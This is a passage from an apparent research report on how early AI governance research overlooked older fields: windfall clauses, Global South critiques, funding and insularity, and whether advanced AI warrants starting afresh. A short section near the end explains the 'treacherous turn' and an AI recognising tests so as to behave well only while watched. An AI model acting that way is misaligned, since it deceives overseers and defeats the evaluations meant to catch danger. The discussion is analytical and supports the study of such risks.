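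A windfall plan could also change how companies compete, which ABS was never meant to do. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' race model. Its main finding is that, if no clear leader has emerged, an early clause can in theory secure complete safety and leave every company better off. In the race model with five equal teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.2 and can expect 4 per cent of the prize. If the winner must give each of the four losers 19.5 per cent and keep only 22 per cent, beating a rival is worth only 2.5 per cent of the prize. That is too little to justify reducing safety, so every team chooses complete safety and can expect 20 per cent.

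But that winner gives 78 per cent of the prize to rivals. Under the illustrative schedule, a firm with a $5 trillion profit would give up about a tenth of it, to be spent on the public. A clause designed to reduce poverty may therefore do little to slow a race.

By this report's four questions, O'Keefe and colleagues' conference paper overlooked a relevant literature but did not reinvent it. Its main idea was different, because governments had never used access and benefit-sharing (ABS) to distribute a general surplus. The ABS literature was easy to find and would have improved the paper's advice. The paper might have added a minimum payment based on turnover, and tied the promise to share profits to something AI companies need, as the WHO tied vaccine pledges to access to viruses. For instance, a government could require this promise from any company that wants a public contract, or cheap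 land and power for its data centres.

### Bargains and donations since 2025

Dennis and colleagues come closer to that kind of bargain, suggesting that countries could receive computing power or access to AI systems in exchange for following international safety standards. The idea has obvious appeal for governments that lead in AI, but Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries could use the benefits to coerce weaker ones, or withdraw them once a country depended on them. Development scholars have asked more broadly who set the terms of this debate.

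For now, they recommend low-risk steps, such as paying for internet access and other basic infrastructure. About a third of the world's people lack a reliable internet connection, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37 per cent were online in 2023. Free access to a powerful AI system would do little for someone who cannot get online. They also want a permanent forum where poorer countries can help design larger schemes.

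In February 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked for $3 billion for a global fund to help developing countries build AI skills, data and computing power. At the Cali Fund's rate of 0.1 per cent of turnover, companies with combined annual sales of $3 trillion could provide that in a year. But at that rate the Cali Fund had only $10,000 in pledges, so how a fund obliges companies to pay matters far more than the percentage it asks for. Negotiators from poorer countries have reached the same conclusion about vaccines. At the November talks, Indonesia said on behalf of a group of them that they did not want to depend on charity in the next pandemic.

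## What did development scholars and Global South authors find missing from the early agendas?

Indonesia's objection to relying on charity would also apply to the founding documents of AI governance research. These documents said little about poorer countries, and mostly described them as future recipients of help from whoever built powerful AI. Since about 2019, writers from the Global South, a loose name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, have asked what those countries could do for themselves. Development scholars had been asking the same about older technologies for decades.

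### Onlookers and recipients

In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe mentions the United States, Europe, China, Canada, Japan and South Korea, but no country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. He predicts that AI will very likely increase inequality between people and adds, in brackets, that it will probably do the same between countries. He spends a few lines on countries that fear exclusion from the AI industry, then turns to how the richer countries and China compete for it. He wants researchers to understand people and elites from different backgrounds so that proposals will "resonate globally" and suit "powerful stakeholders". In that passage, the purpose of understanding people is to persuade them, and he doesn't consider that they might know something the researchers don't.

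Bostrom and colleagues say more, but they treat poorer countries as recipients. They write that if one state could give everyone in the world an excellent life with 0.1 per cent of its income, the most important thing would be to ensure that it gave something. If an excellent life costs $40,000 a year, the figure they use for a basic income, that state's economy would have to be more than 3,700 times the size of the world economy in 2017.

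They also argue that countries should want to insure one another, because nobody is sure who will build advanced AI. They concede that "some locations seem less probable than others", which matters a great deal for poorer countries. Suppose two countries compete for a prize of 100, and each values money by its square root, so each extra unit matters less. If each has an even chance of winning, the gamble is worth only as much to it as a guaranteed 25, so both would rather split the prize. If one country has a 99 per cent chance, its gamble is worth about 98 to it, and it will give up at most about 2 to insure itself. Self-interest therefore produces the least sharing where the countries' chances are most unequal. The argument that the girl in Azerbaijan deserves a share because she bears some of the risk does not have this weakness.

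Bostrom and colleagues propose a goal of "continuity", which means avoiding drastic shifts in who holds wealth and power. It would stop one country from taking everything, which the poorest would welcome, but it would also tend to keep today's rich countries rich. In a footnote, Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that a random reshuffle would, on average, benefit people who start out poor. A government in Haiti might reasonably want less continuity than one in Washington, although their method was meant to find goals that people with very different views would share.

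### Dependency

In the 1960s other Latin American scholars developed Prebisch's argument about who gains from technical progress into dependency theory, which holds that some countries stay poor partly because of their place in the world economy. In a country that sells copper and buys machinery, the railways, ports and political class develop around copper, and foreign buyers and investors largely decide how fast the economy grows. Fernando Henrique Cardoso, a sociologist who later became president of Brazil, and Enzo Faletto argued in 1969 that such a country could still industrialise, but that foreign companies would shape how.

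The strongest version of dependency theory, that poor countries cannot develop while they remain tied to rich ones, has not held up. South Korea became rich while relying first on American aid and then on American customers.

South Korea grew rich by selling goods that its workers made cheaply. Bostrom and colleagues imagine machines that could replace almost all human labour, which would leave a poor country with no cheap labour to sell. Its people might live well on 0.1 per cent of a rich state's income. That much generosity is more realistic than it looks, since rich countries already give about 0.3 per cent of their income in aid. The dependency theorist's objection is that the donor alone decides whether to continue, and the poor country's government would have nothing to bargain with if the payments stopped. In 2025 the United States closed its main aid agency within months of a change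 of president.

### Catching up

In 1952 the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron pointed out that latecomers have an advantage because they can adopt the best existing technology without paying to invent it. Later economists asked why so few countries manage to do this. In 1986 Moses Abramovitz answered that it depends on "social capability", meaning the education, institutions and experience that allow people to use and improve a foreign technology.

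In a well-known example, Samsung bought a memory chip design in 1983 from Micron, a struggling American company. Its engineers in California and South Korea then worked on the next generation, and within about ten years Samsung led the industry. Getting the design was easier than building on it, which took trained engineers, money to lose for years and government support. The economist Alice Amsden stressed that South Korean planners made cheap loans depend on results, especially exports.

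This history helps in judging the popular proposal to give poorer countries AI that anyone may use and modify. The United Nations encourages "digital public goods", meaning open software, data and other material that serve its development goals. Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, examined whether AI systems could qualify. Nobody has yet formally recognised one under the existing standard. In a foreword, the rector of the United Nations University explains that an openly licensed system can remain inaccessible when the data, computers and expertise needed to run it are concentrated elsewhere.

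Stinckwich and colleagues recommend shared public computing, training data in local languages, and local experts who can test a system before a government adopts it. They also want funders to base renewals on regular outcome reports, a mild version of the South Korean bargain. Their survey had only 37 participants, so it is better evidence of what the obstacles are than of how much each one matters.

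Openness also carries a risk that Samsung's suppliers did not face. The Asian Development Bank, which paid for the study, warns in the foreword that publishing every component of an AI system could make misuse easier. Policymakers have to weigh that risk against how much local engineers can learn from what is published, and early governance researchers concentrated on the misuse.

### What happened to transferred technology

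In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water for it. India promised to use them for peaceful purposes. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor and called the test a peaceful explosion. The main suppliers then formed a group to restrict nuclear exports, and its rules also applied to countries that had kept their promises.

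Other efforts to transfer technology achieved very little. Governments negotiated for years over a United Nations code of conduct on technology transfer, but abandoned the effort in 1985 without agreement. A 1994 World Trade Organization agreement obliges rich countries to encourage their companies to transfer technology to the poorest members. Suerie Moon, a global health scholar, reviewed the rich countries' own reports for 1999 to 2007 and found that only about a fifth of the programmes they listed involved technology transfer aimed at those members.

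Dennis and colleagues suggested that countries could receive computing power or access to AI in return for following safety standards. The reactor deal was a similar bargain, and its history is a reason to ask exactly what the supplier hands over. If a country uses an AI system over the internet, the supplier can cut it off for breaking the rules, but local engineers learn little about how to build one. If the supplier provides the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, local engineers can study and adapt them, but the supplier can never take them back. A supplier worried about catastrophe will prefer the first arrangement and a country hoping to catch up will prefer the second, so calling both "access" helps neither side much.

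### What the critics argued

The Indian legal scholar Chinmayi Arun wrote an early and much-cited criticism, "AI and the Global South", in 2019. She uses "South" for people as well as countries, so it includes marginalised groups in rich countries and excludes the elites of poor ones. She is concerned about people who live under AI systems that strangers designed for other places, and who often have no courts or regulators that could help them. She wants designers to begin from human rights and local circumstances. Facebook's record in Myanmar shows the kind of harm she means. Reuters reported that in early 2015 the company had only two people who could review posts in Burmese, while users were spreading hatred of the Rohingya minority. Arun writes about AI in general and does not aim her criticism at the group at Oxford.

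In "Decolonial AI" (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac extend the criticism to AI research and governance as a whole. They borrow the term "coloniality" for patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, and they look for these patterns in who labels data for AI companies, who serves as a test population and who writes the guidelines. One of their examples is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tried out its methods in Nigerian and Kenyan elections before using them in richer countries. The methods probably didn't change many votes, but the complaint is about where the company chose to experiment. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, so the criticism came partly from inside the industry.

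Png's 2022 paper is about governance in a broad sense that includes company principles and national strategies. She argues that people from the South can challenge rules that exclude them, interpret risks using their knowledge of local history, and offer alternatives, such as alliances among Southern countries. She also describes a "paradox of participation", in which institutions invite people in while the arrangements that harm them stay the same. By that argument, more seats at a summit would not be enough to meet the criticism.

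The fourth criticism comes closest to the early field's own views. In *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) accept that an AI catastrophe is plausible, but object that the vast majority of research on preventing one looks only at the United States, China and Europe. As evidence, they cite a 2023 recruitment round in which Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, stated a preference for specialists in American, European, British or Chinese AI policy.

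They had ties to the field. Ben Garfinkel, whose help Dafoe had acknowledged in 2018, helped them with the paper, and Maas commented on a draft. They call the neglect understandable, because most observers see poorer countries as marginal to building advanced AI, but they give four reasons to think otherwise.

- Some of these countries could host the supercomputers or commercial data centres that train advanced models.
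- Companies might keep releasing powerful models openly, and people anywhere could then modify them.
- Companies rely on human feedback to train models, and they hire many of the people who give it in poorer countries.
- These countries have often shaped international rules, and could do so again.

For government machines, the first reason was weak in 2023. Abungu and colleagues note that India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme and that four of them were among the world's 500 fastest. The fastest Indian machine on that list could do about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> low-precision calculations per second, the kind used in AI training. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, which would have taken the Indian machine more than three years running continuously. Commercial data centres support the reason better. In 2025 OpenAI and its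 partners announced a very large one in the United Arab Emirates, a member of the main group of developing countries at the United Nations. But it depends on American chips, which the companies cannot export there without the US government's permission, so the host has less control over it than its location suggests.

Supplying human feedback gives countries similarly limited leverage. In 2023 TIME reported that Kenyan workers had earned less than two dollars an hour labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI. Kenya could in theory demand safety measures in return for such work, but a company can move the work to another country within weeks. Dependency theorists described this kind of weak bargaining position.

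The fourth reason is the strongest, because it rests on past events. Abungu and colleagues discuss how developing countries argued that public health mattered more than patents. In 2001 those countries won a World Trade Organization declaration confirming their right to license cheaper versions of patented medicines. The paper also covers the argument that cutting carbon emissions would hold back poor countries' growth, which helped exempt those countries from binding targets in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. Abungu and colleagues ask what would follow if poorer countries decided that highly capable AI was essential to their development. Safety rules might then look like a rich countries' plot to keep them behind.

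This gives researchers who worry about catastrophe their own reason to listen, but it also treats the countries largely as potential weak links. Abungu and colleagues agree that protecting people there from ordinary AI harms is important, but their paper doesn't cover it. Arun and Png would probably object that researchers should pay attention to a government whether or not it endangers the rest of the world.

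### What the early researchers could reply

The simplest defence of the early agendas is that researchers studied the places where advanced AI was likely to appear. A dozen researchers who wanted to prevent a reckless race had good reason to learn about the US and Chinese governments and a few companies first.

That defence works for the parts of Dafoe's agenda about races and security. It is much weaker for the part on ideal governance, where he asks which values "humanity" would want its institutions to pursue, because most of humanity lives in the countries he leaves out. His examples of arms control are American and Soviet, but those countries also took part in the history of his model, an international agency that inspects and authorises sanctions. India fought over the inspection powers of the International Atomic Energy Agency when governments were designing it in the 1950s, and in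 1967 Latin American states agreed to ban nuclear weapons from their region.

Defenders can also point out that effective altruism, which supplied much of the field's money and staff, began with global poverty. Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell in 2007 to find the charities that save the most lives per dollar, and it has often recommended charities that protect African children from malaria. In 2009 Toby Ord helped start Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity. Dafoe thanks both men in his agenda, and their work shows that people in the movement did care about the poor.

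But caring about people is different from studying their politics. When the *Boston Review* debated effective altruism in 2015, the economist Daron Acemoglu worried that charities that take over a state's work may weaken the state. Angus Deaton, who won the Nobel prize in economics that year, also criticized the movement. GiveWell's supporters could answer that a bed net can save a child's life whatever happens to the health ministry. Still, a donor comparing charities naturally sees a poor country as a place where money does good, as does Bostrom and colleagues' super-rich state.

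### Who takes part now

The early researchers' blind spot was common in rich countries. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena collected 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI from around the world and found that African and South American countries had taken part only through international organisations. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven rich countries took part in all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none.

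Poorer countries have since gained more places in international AI governance. Kenya was the only African country among the ten members that launched an international network of government AI safety institutes in November 2024. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel of 40 experts, with no more than two from any country. It also agreed to create a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all governments, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

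In the same month India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series that Britain had begun in 2023 and the first in a developing country. The British summit had been about the dangers of the most advanced models, while India's gave much more room to access, skills and economic development. Abungu and colleagues had warned that poorer countries might come to see powerful AI as essential to their growth, and the organisers in New Delhi chose a theme close to that view. Researchers who want strict limits on such systems will have to persuade these governments, and will probably have to offer them something in return.

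The early field's successors have also changed their minds about whom to include. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) cites "The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions", which Dafoe's former centre published, and an Oxford report on "voice and access" whose authors include Adan, Garfinkel and Dennis.

Png's paradox of participation still applies to the new bodies. The scientific panel can summarise evidence but not prescribe policy, and the Dialogue ends with its chairs' summary of what governments said. Neither body deals with military AI or can require anything of the companies that build the most advanced systems.

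## Why did the field grow apart from the older disciplines?

The early researchers could have found nearly all of the older works in a university library. They cited some, such as Perrow's and Braithwaite's, and missed others, such as Loury's. Most explanations for the gap, such as rich donors or closed online forums, address why researchers missed some works, but a good explanation also has to fit the fact that they knew others.

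### A few large donors

Critics often point first to funding. Cremer and Kemp searched Open Philanthropy's online database on 1 December 2021 and found $196 million in grants for risks from AI, though not all of them concerned existential risk. They counted another $99 million for biosecurity and more than $37 million for global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy had given over $14 million to Bostrom's institute and $55 million to set up CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University. Elon Musk had given the Future of Life Institute its first $10 million.

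Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, now spends far more on AI than those sums. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, more than Cremer and Kemp had counted for AI over the grantmaker's whole history.

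Other donors have arrived, but none gives nearly as much as Coefficient Giving. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a directory for grant seekers, lists eleven funders. By its figures, Coefficient Giving provided a little under three-quarters of the money in 2025 and will provide a little over half in 2026, though many of the numbers are guesses and some grants may appear twice. Coefficient Giving still depends mainly on Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that other donors supplied more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed to all causes in 2025. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic in 2021. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that the couple later moved that stake, worth an estimated $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle, partly to dispel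 any perception of a conflict of interest.

Donors could have widened the gap by making researchers afraid to express unwelcome ideas. Cremer and Kemp describe such fear in an online post about *Democratising Risk*, which they called the most emotionally draining paper they had ever written. It went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they had picked as likely sceptics. They say that some people, often senior scholars, tried to stop publication, largely for fear of offending donors. Reviewers who identified strongly with effective altruism reacted worst. Others thanked the pair in private and said they would not have dared to write it.

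Several grantmakers replied under the post. One promised that such criticism would not count against Cremer and Kemp or their institutions in any decision he made. Another wrote that whoever had warned them did not speak for Open Philanthropy. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, offered to help fund critical work. One reader thought the paper had met hostility because it took on too much and asserted more than it argued for. Cremer and Kemp admitted that they did not know whether the fear of donors was warranted. But even a groundless fear can keep people quiet, and a promise made after publication can't help a paper that was already abandoned in draft.

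Fear of donors may explain why researchers avoided attacking the donors' beliefs. It doesn't explain most of the missing citations, because donors would not have objected to citations of Loury on patent races or Leveson on flawed requirements.

Funding probably mattered too. A young economist has to impress other economists to get a job, and one who presented a race model without mentioning patent races would have been corrected at the first seminar. Grants from donors who already cared about advanced AI let researchers work without impressing economists, so they missed those corrections.

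### How newcomers learned what to read

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, studied how people in AI safety come to share an outlook. Their article, "Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety", appeared in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls it an ethnography, a study based on observing a community's habits and meeting places. The researchers looked at four of these: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

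Ahmed and colleagues open with an imaginary student. She joins a campus group that reads *Superintelligence*, follows the debates on the forums, and decides to work on risks from AI. She takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends her evenings reading safety papers that other forum members have posted. Ahmed and colleagues call the people around her an epistemic community, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so its ideas reach all three.

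Students on this path can read Leveson, but no step directs them to her work. Forecasting teaches them to express a disagreement as a difference between two probabilities, which suits questions about when advanced AI will arrive better than questions about who supervises it. Prizes are open to outsiders, but insiders usually choose the winners. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt that November, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its staff's estimates about advanced AI. The prize had little for an entrant who thought the staff were asking the wrong questions.

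Some insiders agreed. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 specialists what mistakes the AI safety community had made, and insularity was among the answers. In January 2023 a group of effective altruists posted "Doing EA Better" under a shared pseudonym. They complained that members of the movement trusted one another's blog posts over outside specialists and kept reinventing what academics already knew. The pseudonym suggests that they feared for their careers, but readers of the movement's forum voted the post up to 261 points, which suggests that the movement was open to at least some criticism.

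Ahmed and colleagues chiefly studied AI safety as it stood after 2021, so their findings apply to the early governance researchers only by extension. They also had no comparison group, and economists have their own blogs, job market and reading lists too. Roytburg and Miller come closer to a comparison in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They took 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, used keywords to sort the authors into AI safety or AI ethics (the study of bias, accountability and other present harms), and mapped who wrote with whom. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one group. Among collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent were with another safety specialist, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2 per cent.

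AI ethics researchers have mostly had different donors and forums, yet they kept to themselves almost as much. This counts against explanations specific to effective altruism. The division may also be less sharp than the headline figure suggests. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had used the vocabulary of both camps. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and did not study governance or risk regulation, so their work cannot show how far either camp was from the older disciplines.

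### Who checked the papers

Peer review, in which other specialists examine a paper before it is accepted, is the usual defence against reinvention, but many AI safety researchers do without it. The best account of this is Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, which covers technical safety research, not governance. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds AI safety research.

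Researchers told the publication Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time at the frontier of AI. Many post their findings on a preprint server instead, or on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about advanced AI. Its stricter offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits writers whom existing members trust, and a job in the field isn't enough. David Krueger, a computer scientist in Montreal, listed the reasons that researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding academic venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

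Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what goes on inside a trained model. Specialists in natural language processing, the older study of how computers handle text, complained to the publication Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability seldom engage with the established conferences and so "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. In a 2024 paper, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe offered one reason for the subject's popularity: "Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

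Better reviewing would probably have helped there, because the reviewers would have been specialists in the methods the newcomers had missed. Peer review did much less for the early governance research that went through it. The journal *AI & Society* published the Oxford race model with the economics still missing. The conference on AI, Ethics, and Society accepted Maas's paper on normal accidents, which drew on the older literature. Two years later it accepted the short version of the Windfall Clause, which had missed some of that literature, presumably because the reviewers knew AI but not treaties on plants.

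Mainstream review has problems too. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the issue of *First Monday* that carried Ahmed's article, claim that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what can appear in mainstream computer science publications (quoted in Hendrix 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). If they are right, sending more governance papers to those publications would have brought in the preferences of a different set of donors.

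### What the authors had studied

The authors' own training fits the record better than money or publishing does.

| Work | Authors' main background | Closest older work | Cited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, 2013 | Mathematics, philosophy | Patent races | No |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Machine learning | Safety science | No |
| Dafoe, 2018 | Political science | Perrow on accidents | Yes |
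| Maas, 2018 | Law | Perrow on accidents | Yes |
| Han and colleagues, 2019 | Computer science | Patent races | No |
| O'Keefe and colleagues, 2019 | Law (lead author) | Biodiversity law | No |
| Clark and Hadfield, 2020 | Law and economics (Hadfield) | Braithwaite on regulation | Yes |
| Stafford and colleagues, 2022 | Political science | Patent races | Yes |

Political scientists who study nuclear weapons come across Perrow's work through Sagan's, and a scholar of law and economics can hardly avoid Braithwaite. Mathematicians and machine-learning researchers have no such reason to come across Loury or Leveson. Legal training can also be narrow. The Windfall Clause deals carefully with corporate law but overlooks biodiversity law, a separate specialism with its own journals and conferences.

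The sample is only eight cases, and critics drew attention to several of them because of what they left out. Having a colleague who knew the older literature did not always prevent a team from overlooking it, as Brundage's knowledge of responsible innovation suggests. Even so, the pattern predicts which older works a given team would miss, which fear of donors does not predict.

Effective altruists also had a habit that made the gap easier to fall into. They look for neglected problems. Coefficient Giving says it aims at "the most important and neglected problems" in its AI and biosecurity work, and Berger does not want to lose its willingness to bet on topics that are "neglected (and sometimes weird)". The careers charity 80,000 Hours turned the idea into a formula:

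good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in effort) × (percentage increase in effort ÷ extra person)

The last term measures neglect. If 12 people work on AI governance, one more raises the effort by about 8 per cent. If 1,200 scholars of accidents, regulation and arms control are also working on the same underlying problems, one more person raises it by less than 0.1 per cent, and joining looks a hundred times less valuable. If only a tenth of the older scholars' work bears on AI, the newcomer adds about 0.75 per cent, which is still only one-eleventh of the original 8 per cent.

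Whether a problem looks neglected depends heavily on how broadly someone defines the field, and people who had already chosen AI had good reason to define it narrowly, even without being dishonest. A comparison by subject heading, such as Bostrom's between work on existential risk and work on the dung fly, will always miss a book like Perrow's, which explains catastrophes without using the term "existential risk". Applying the neglectedness criterion carefully should have led people to the older disciplines, since nobody can tell whether a problem is neglected without finding out who already works on it.

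### Hurry and disdain

Researchers who expect powerful AI within a few years have a reason not to read older work. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a safety non-profit, told Transformer that someone who expects it in two years may feel that "We can't be standing around writing." Donors feel the same pressure. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who wants others in his field to work on AI safety, 12 days after first speaking with him. A typical grant there now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator.

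Urgency explains present-day haste better than the early gap. Bostrom was writing about a distant danger in 2002. Armstrong and colleagues had three years between their report and the journal version to look up patent races, and Loury's article can be read in an afternoon. Some of the work that draws most fully on economics, such as Fudenberg and Koh's, appeared in 2026, when people expected advanced AI much sooner than they had in 2013. If urgency had been the main cause, the gap should have widened.

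Academics mostly ignored the subject. Krueger told Transformer that until recently they had written off alignment, the effort to give AI systems the aims people intend, as "very fringe". Saphra compared their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. American federal agencies have shown little interest in funding such research, which pushed it further towards private donors. Attitudes have changed fast, and applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years.

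Disdain kept scholars in the older disciplines from joining, reviewing or correcting the early work. AI governance researchers could still cite them, and Armstrong and colleagues could use Loury's results whether or not he approved of the field. Some established scholars did not share the disdain. Posner, for example, paid attention to superintelligent robots. Some AI governance researchers also started afresh on principle, because they thought advanced AI was too new for the old methods.

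### How often other fields do the same

Robert Merton, an American sociologist of science, would not have found any of this strange. In "Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery" (1961), he argued that several people normally make the same scientific discovery independently, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. Of the 264 multiple discoveries he had studied with Elinor Barber, 179 involved two people, 51 involved three, and two involved nine. Merton added that his theory was itself a multiple discovery, since thinkers had been arriving at it since the early nineteenth century.

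Merton's cases of independent discovery only partly excuse the early AI researchers. Many of his discoverers, such as Newton and Leibniz with calculus, worked at about the same time and could not have read one another. Armstrong and colleagues published more than thirty years after Loury, so they could have read his work.

It is fairer to compare AI governance research with established disciplines, which also overlook earlier work. In 1994 the journal *Diabetes Care* published a peer-reviewed paper in which Mary Tai presented as new a method for finding the area under a curve of blood sugar readings. It was the trapezoidal rule, which students learn in first-year calculus. In 2011 Karen Robinson and Steven Goodman examined more than a thousand reports of clinical trials and found that the typical report cited about a fifth of the earlier trials on the same question. Those earlier trials were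 in the researchers' own field, where ignoring past results can harm patients, so it is not unusual for a philosopher to miss an economics article.

Merton also thought that people who look for precursors can overdo it. He called them adumbrationists, because they find a faint hint of a new idea in an old book and then deny that the idea was new. It would be this kind of mistake to conclude that Tullock had already modelled the AI race because his contests and the Oxford race model give the same fractions, since nobody outside Tullock's contest gets hurt.

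Such omissions are common, so the main thing to explain in AI governance is why they lasted so long. Among the race models discussed here, the first to make the comparison with patent races was Stafford and colleagues' in 2022, nine years after the original model. The original authors' training explains the first omission. The nine-year delay is better explained by donors not requiring an economist's approval, members of the community mostly reading one another, and economists not being interested.

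## Was advanced AI different enough to justify starting from first principles?

Some researchers had reasons for starting from first principles. In 2002, Bostrom called existential risks "a different kind of beast" and warned against relying on institutions developed in response to other dangers. With Dafoe and Flynn, he later recommended "first-principles thinking" for a world with superintelligence. Neglecting older literatures because of this belief would be easier to defend than neglecting them because of what grants funded and reading lists included.

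### The case for starting afresh

The early texts give their reasons in scattered remarks, which fit together roughly like this.

1. Older methods of managing risk rely on a record of past accidents. They assume that a technology changes slowly enough for the record to stay useful, and that the hazard is passive.
2. Advanced AI has no such record. Developers replace their best models within months, and a capable system might act against the people who control it.
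3. A method is unreliable where its assumptions are false.
4. So researchers could not simply apply the older methods to advanced AI.

The most troubling possibility is that an AI system might act against its controllers. Unlike a flood, such a system could behave better when an inspector is watching. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which a machine cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get its way.

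Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a system has a dangerous fault, and that the fault would show up in 1 test in 100. After 300 clean tests, the chance that the fault exists falls to about 0.5 per cent. But if a dangerous system could recognise tests and behave well in them, it would also pass all 300, and the chance would still be 10 per cent however many tests the developer ran.

### Older fields with the same problems

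Some older methods of estimating risk need records of past accidents, but not all do. Nuclear engineers had to estimate the risk of a meltdown before any large American power reactor had suffered one. A team led by Norman Rasmussen divided the accident into smaller failures, such as a stuck valve or a broken pump, for which records did exist, and combined their probabilities. In 1975 the team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Four years later, a reactor core at Three Mile Island partly melted, after American reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years in total. If the estimate was right, the chance of a melt in that time was about 1 in 40. Engineers can estimate the risk of something that has never happened, though they should not trust the answer too much. AI developers have a harder job, because nobody has failure rates for the parts of a neural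 network.

Regulators have also dealt with products that behave well only during tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States from 2009 with software that detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only while they ran. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road, and the European Union has since made road tests compulsory. People at Volkswagen planned that deception, whereas a treacherous AI would arrive at its own, but a regulator has the same reason to distrust a clean record in both cases. Road testing is harder to apply to AI, because testing a dangerous system in real conditions could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent.

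Some critics see little new in advanced AI. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, reviewed a draft report on advanced AI that Governor Newsom had requested after vetoing SB 1047. The draft listed risks from malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects such as job losses. The group replied that all of these had been part of digital life for decades, and that regulators should write separate rules for each application, such as flight control or hiring.

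The reviewer also attacked the idea of regulating before harm occurs. The draft had called the 1970s a missed chance to secure the internet, although in 1975 the internet protocol was still six years away and nobody had a personal computer on their desk. According to the reviewer, regulators can usefully look ahead three or four years at most. The warning about prediction is fair, but the history covers only harms that people survived. Engineers learned from the Morris worm of 1988, which disrupted a large part of the early internet, but people would not have that chance after an existential catastrophe.

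### The law of the horse

Lawyers had a similar argument about the internet in the 1990s. At a conference on the law of cyberspace, Easterbrook (1996), an American appeals judge, told specialists that their subject should not exist. The title of his paper, *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, borrowed a phrase from a dean at the University of Chicago, who was proud that his law school offered no course on the law of the horse. Courts hear many cases about people who buy horses, race them or get kicked by them. A student who read only those cases would learn little about the law of contracts or injuries, and would understand even the horse cases badly.

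Easterbrook treated rapid change as a reason to avoid special rules. He said that what he knew about computer networks would be out of date "in five years (if not five months!)", so any law he tailored to them would be too. Courts had not yet settled how copyright applied to photocopiers. He wanted lawmakers to develop a sound general law of intellectual property, apply it to networks, and otherwise mostly let people make their own arrangements. Early AI governance researchers also started from the fact that the technology changes fast, but they concluded that old methods would not keep up. Easterbrook's argument applies to their work too, because a theory built around one kind of AI can go out of date faster than a general theory of accidents.

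Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, replied that lawyers could learn something general from the internet. He listed four things that constrain behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning the way people have built the world. In the 1990s, a law against selling pornography to children worked much less well online because sellers could not see that a customer was a child, as they could in a shop. Lawmakers could change the law or require changes to the software, which Lessig called code.

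Code also hides the choices behind it. An AOL chat room held at most 23 people, and users were likely to see that limit as a natural feature of the place, although a programmer had chosen it. A government that regulates through code can likewise escape blame for its choices. Lessig acknowledged that architects and road builders had always had some of this power and that the internet differed only in degree. He thought the difference was large enough to show lawyers something they had missed about regulation everywhere.

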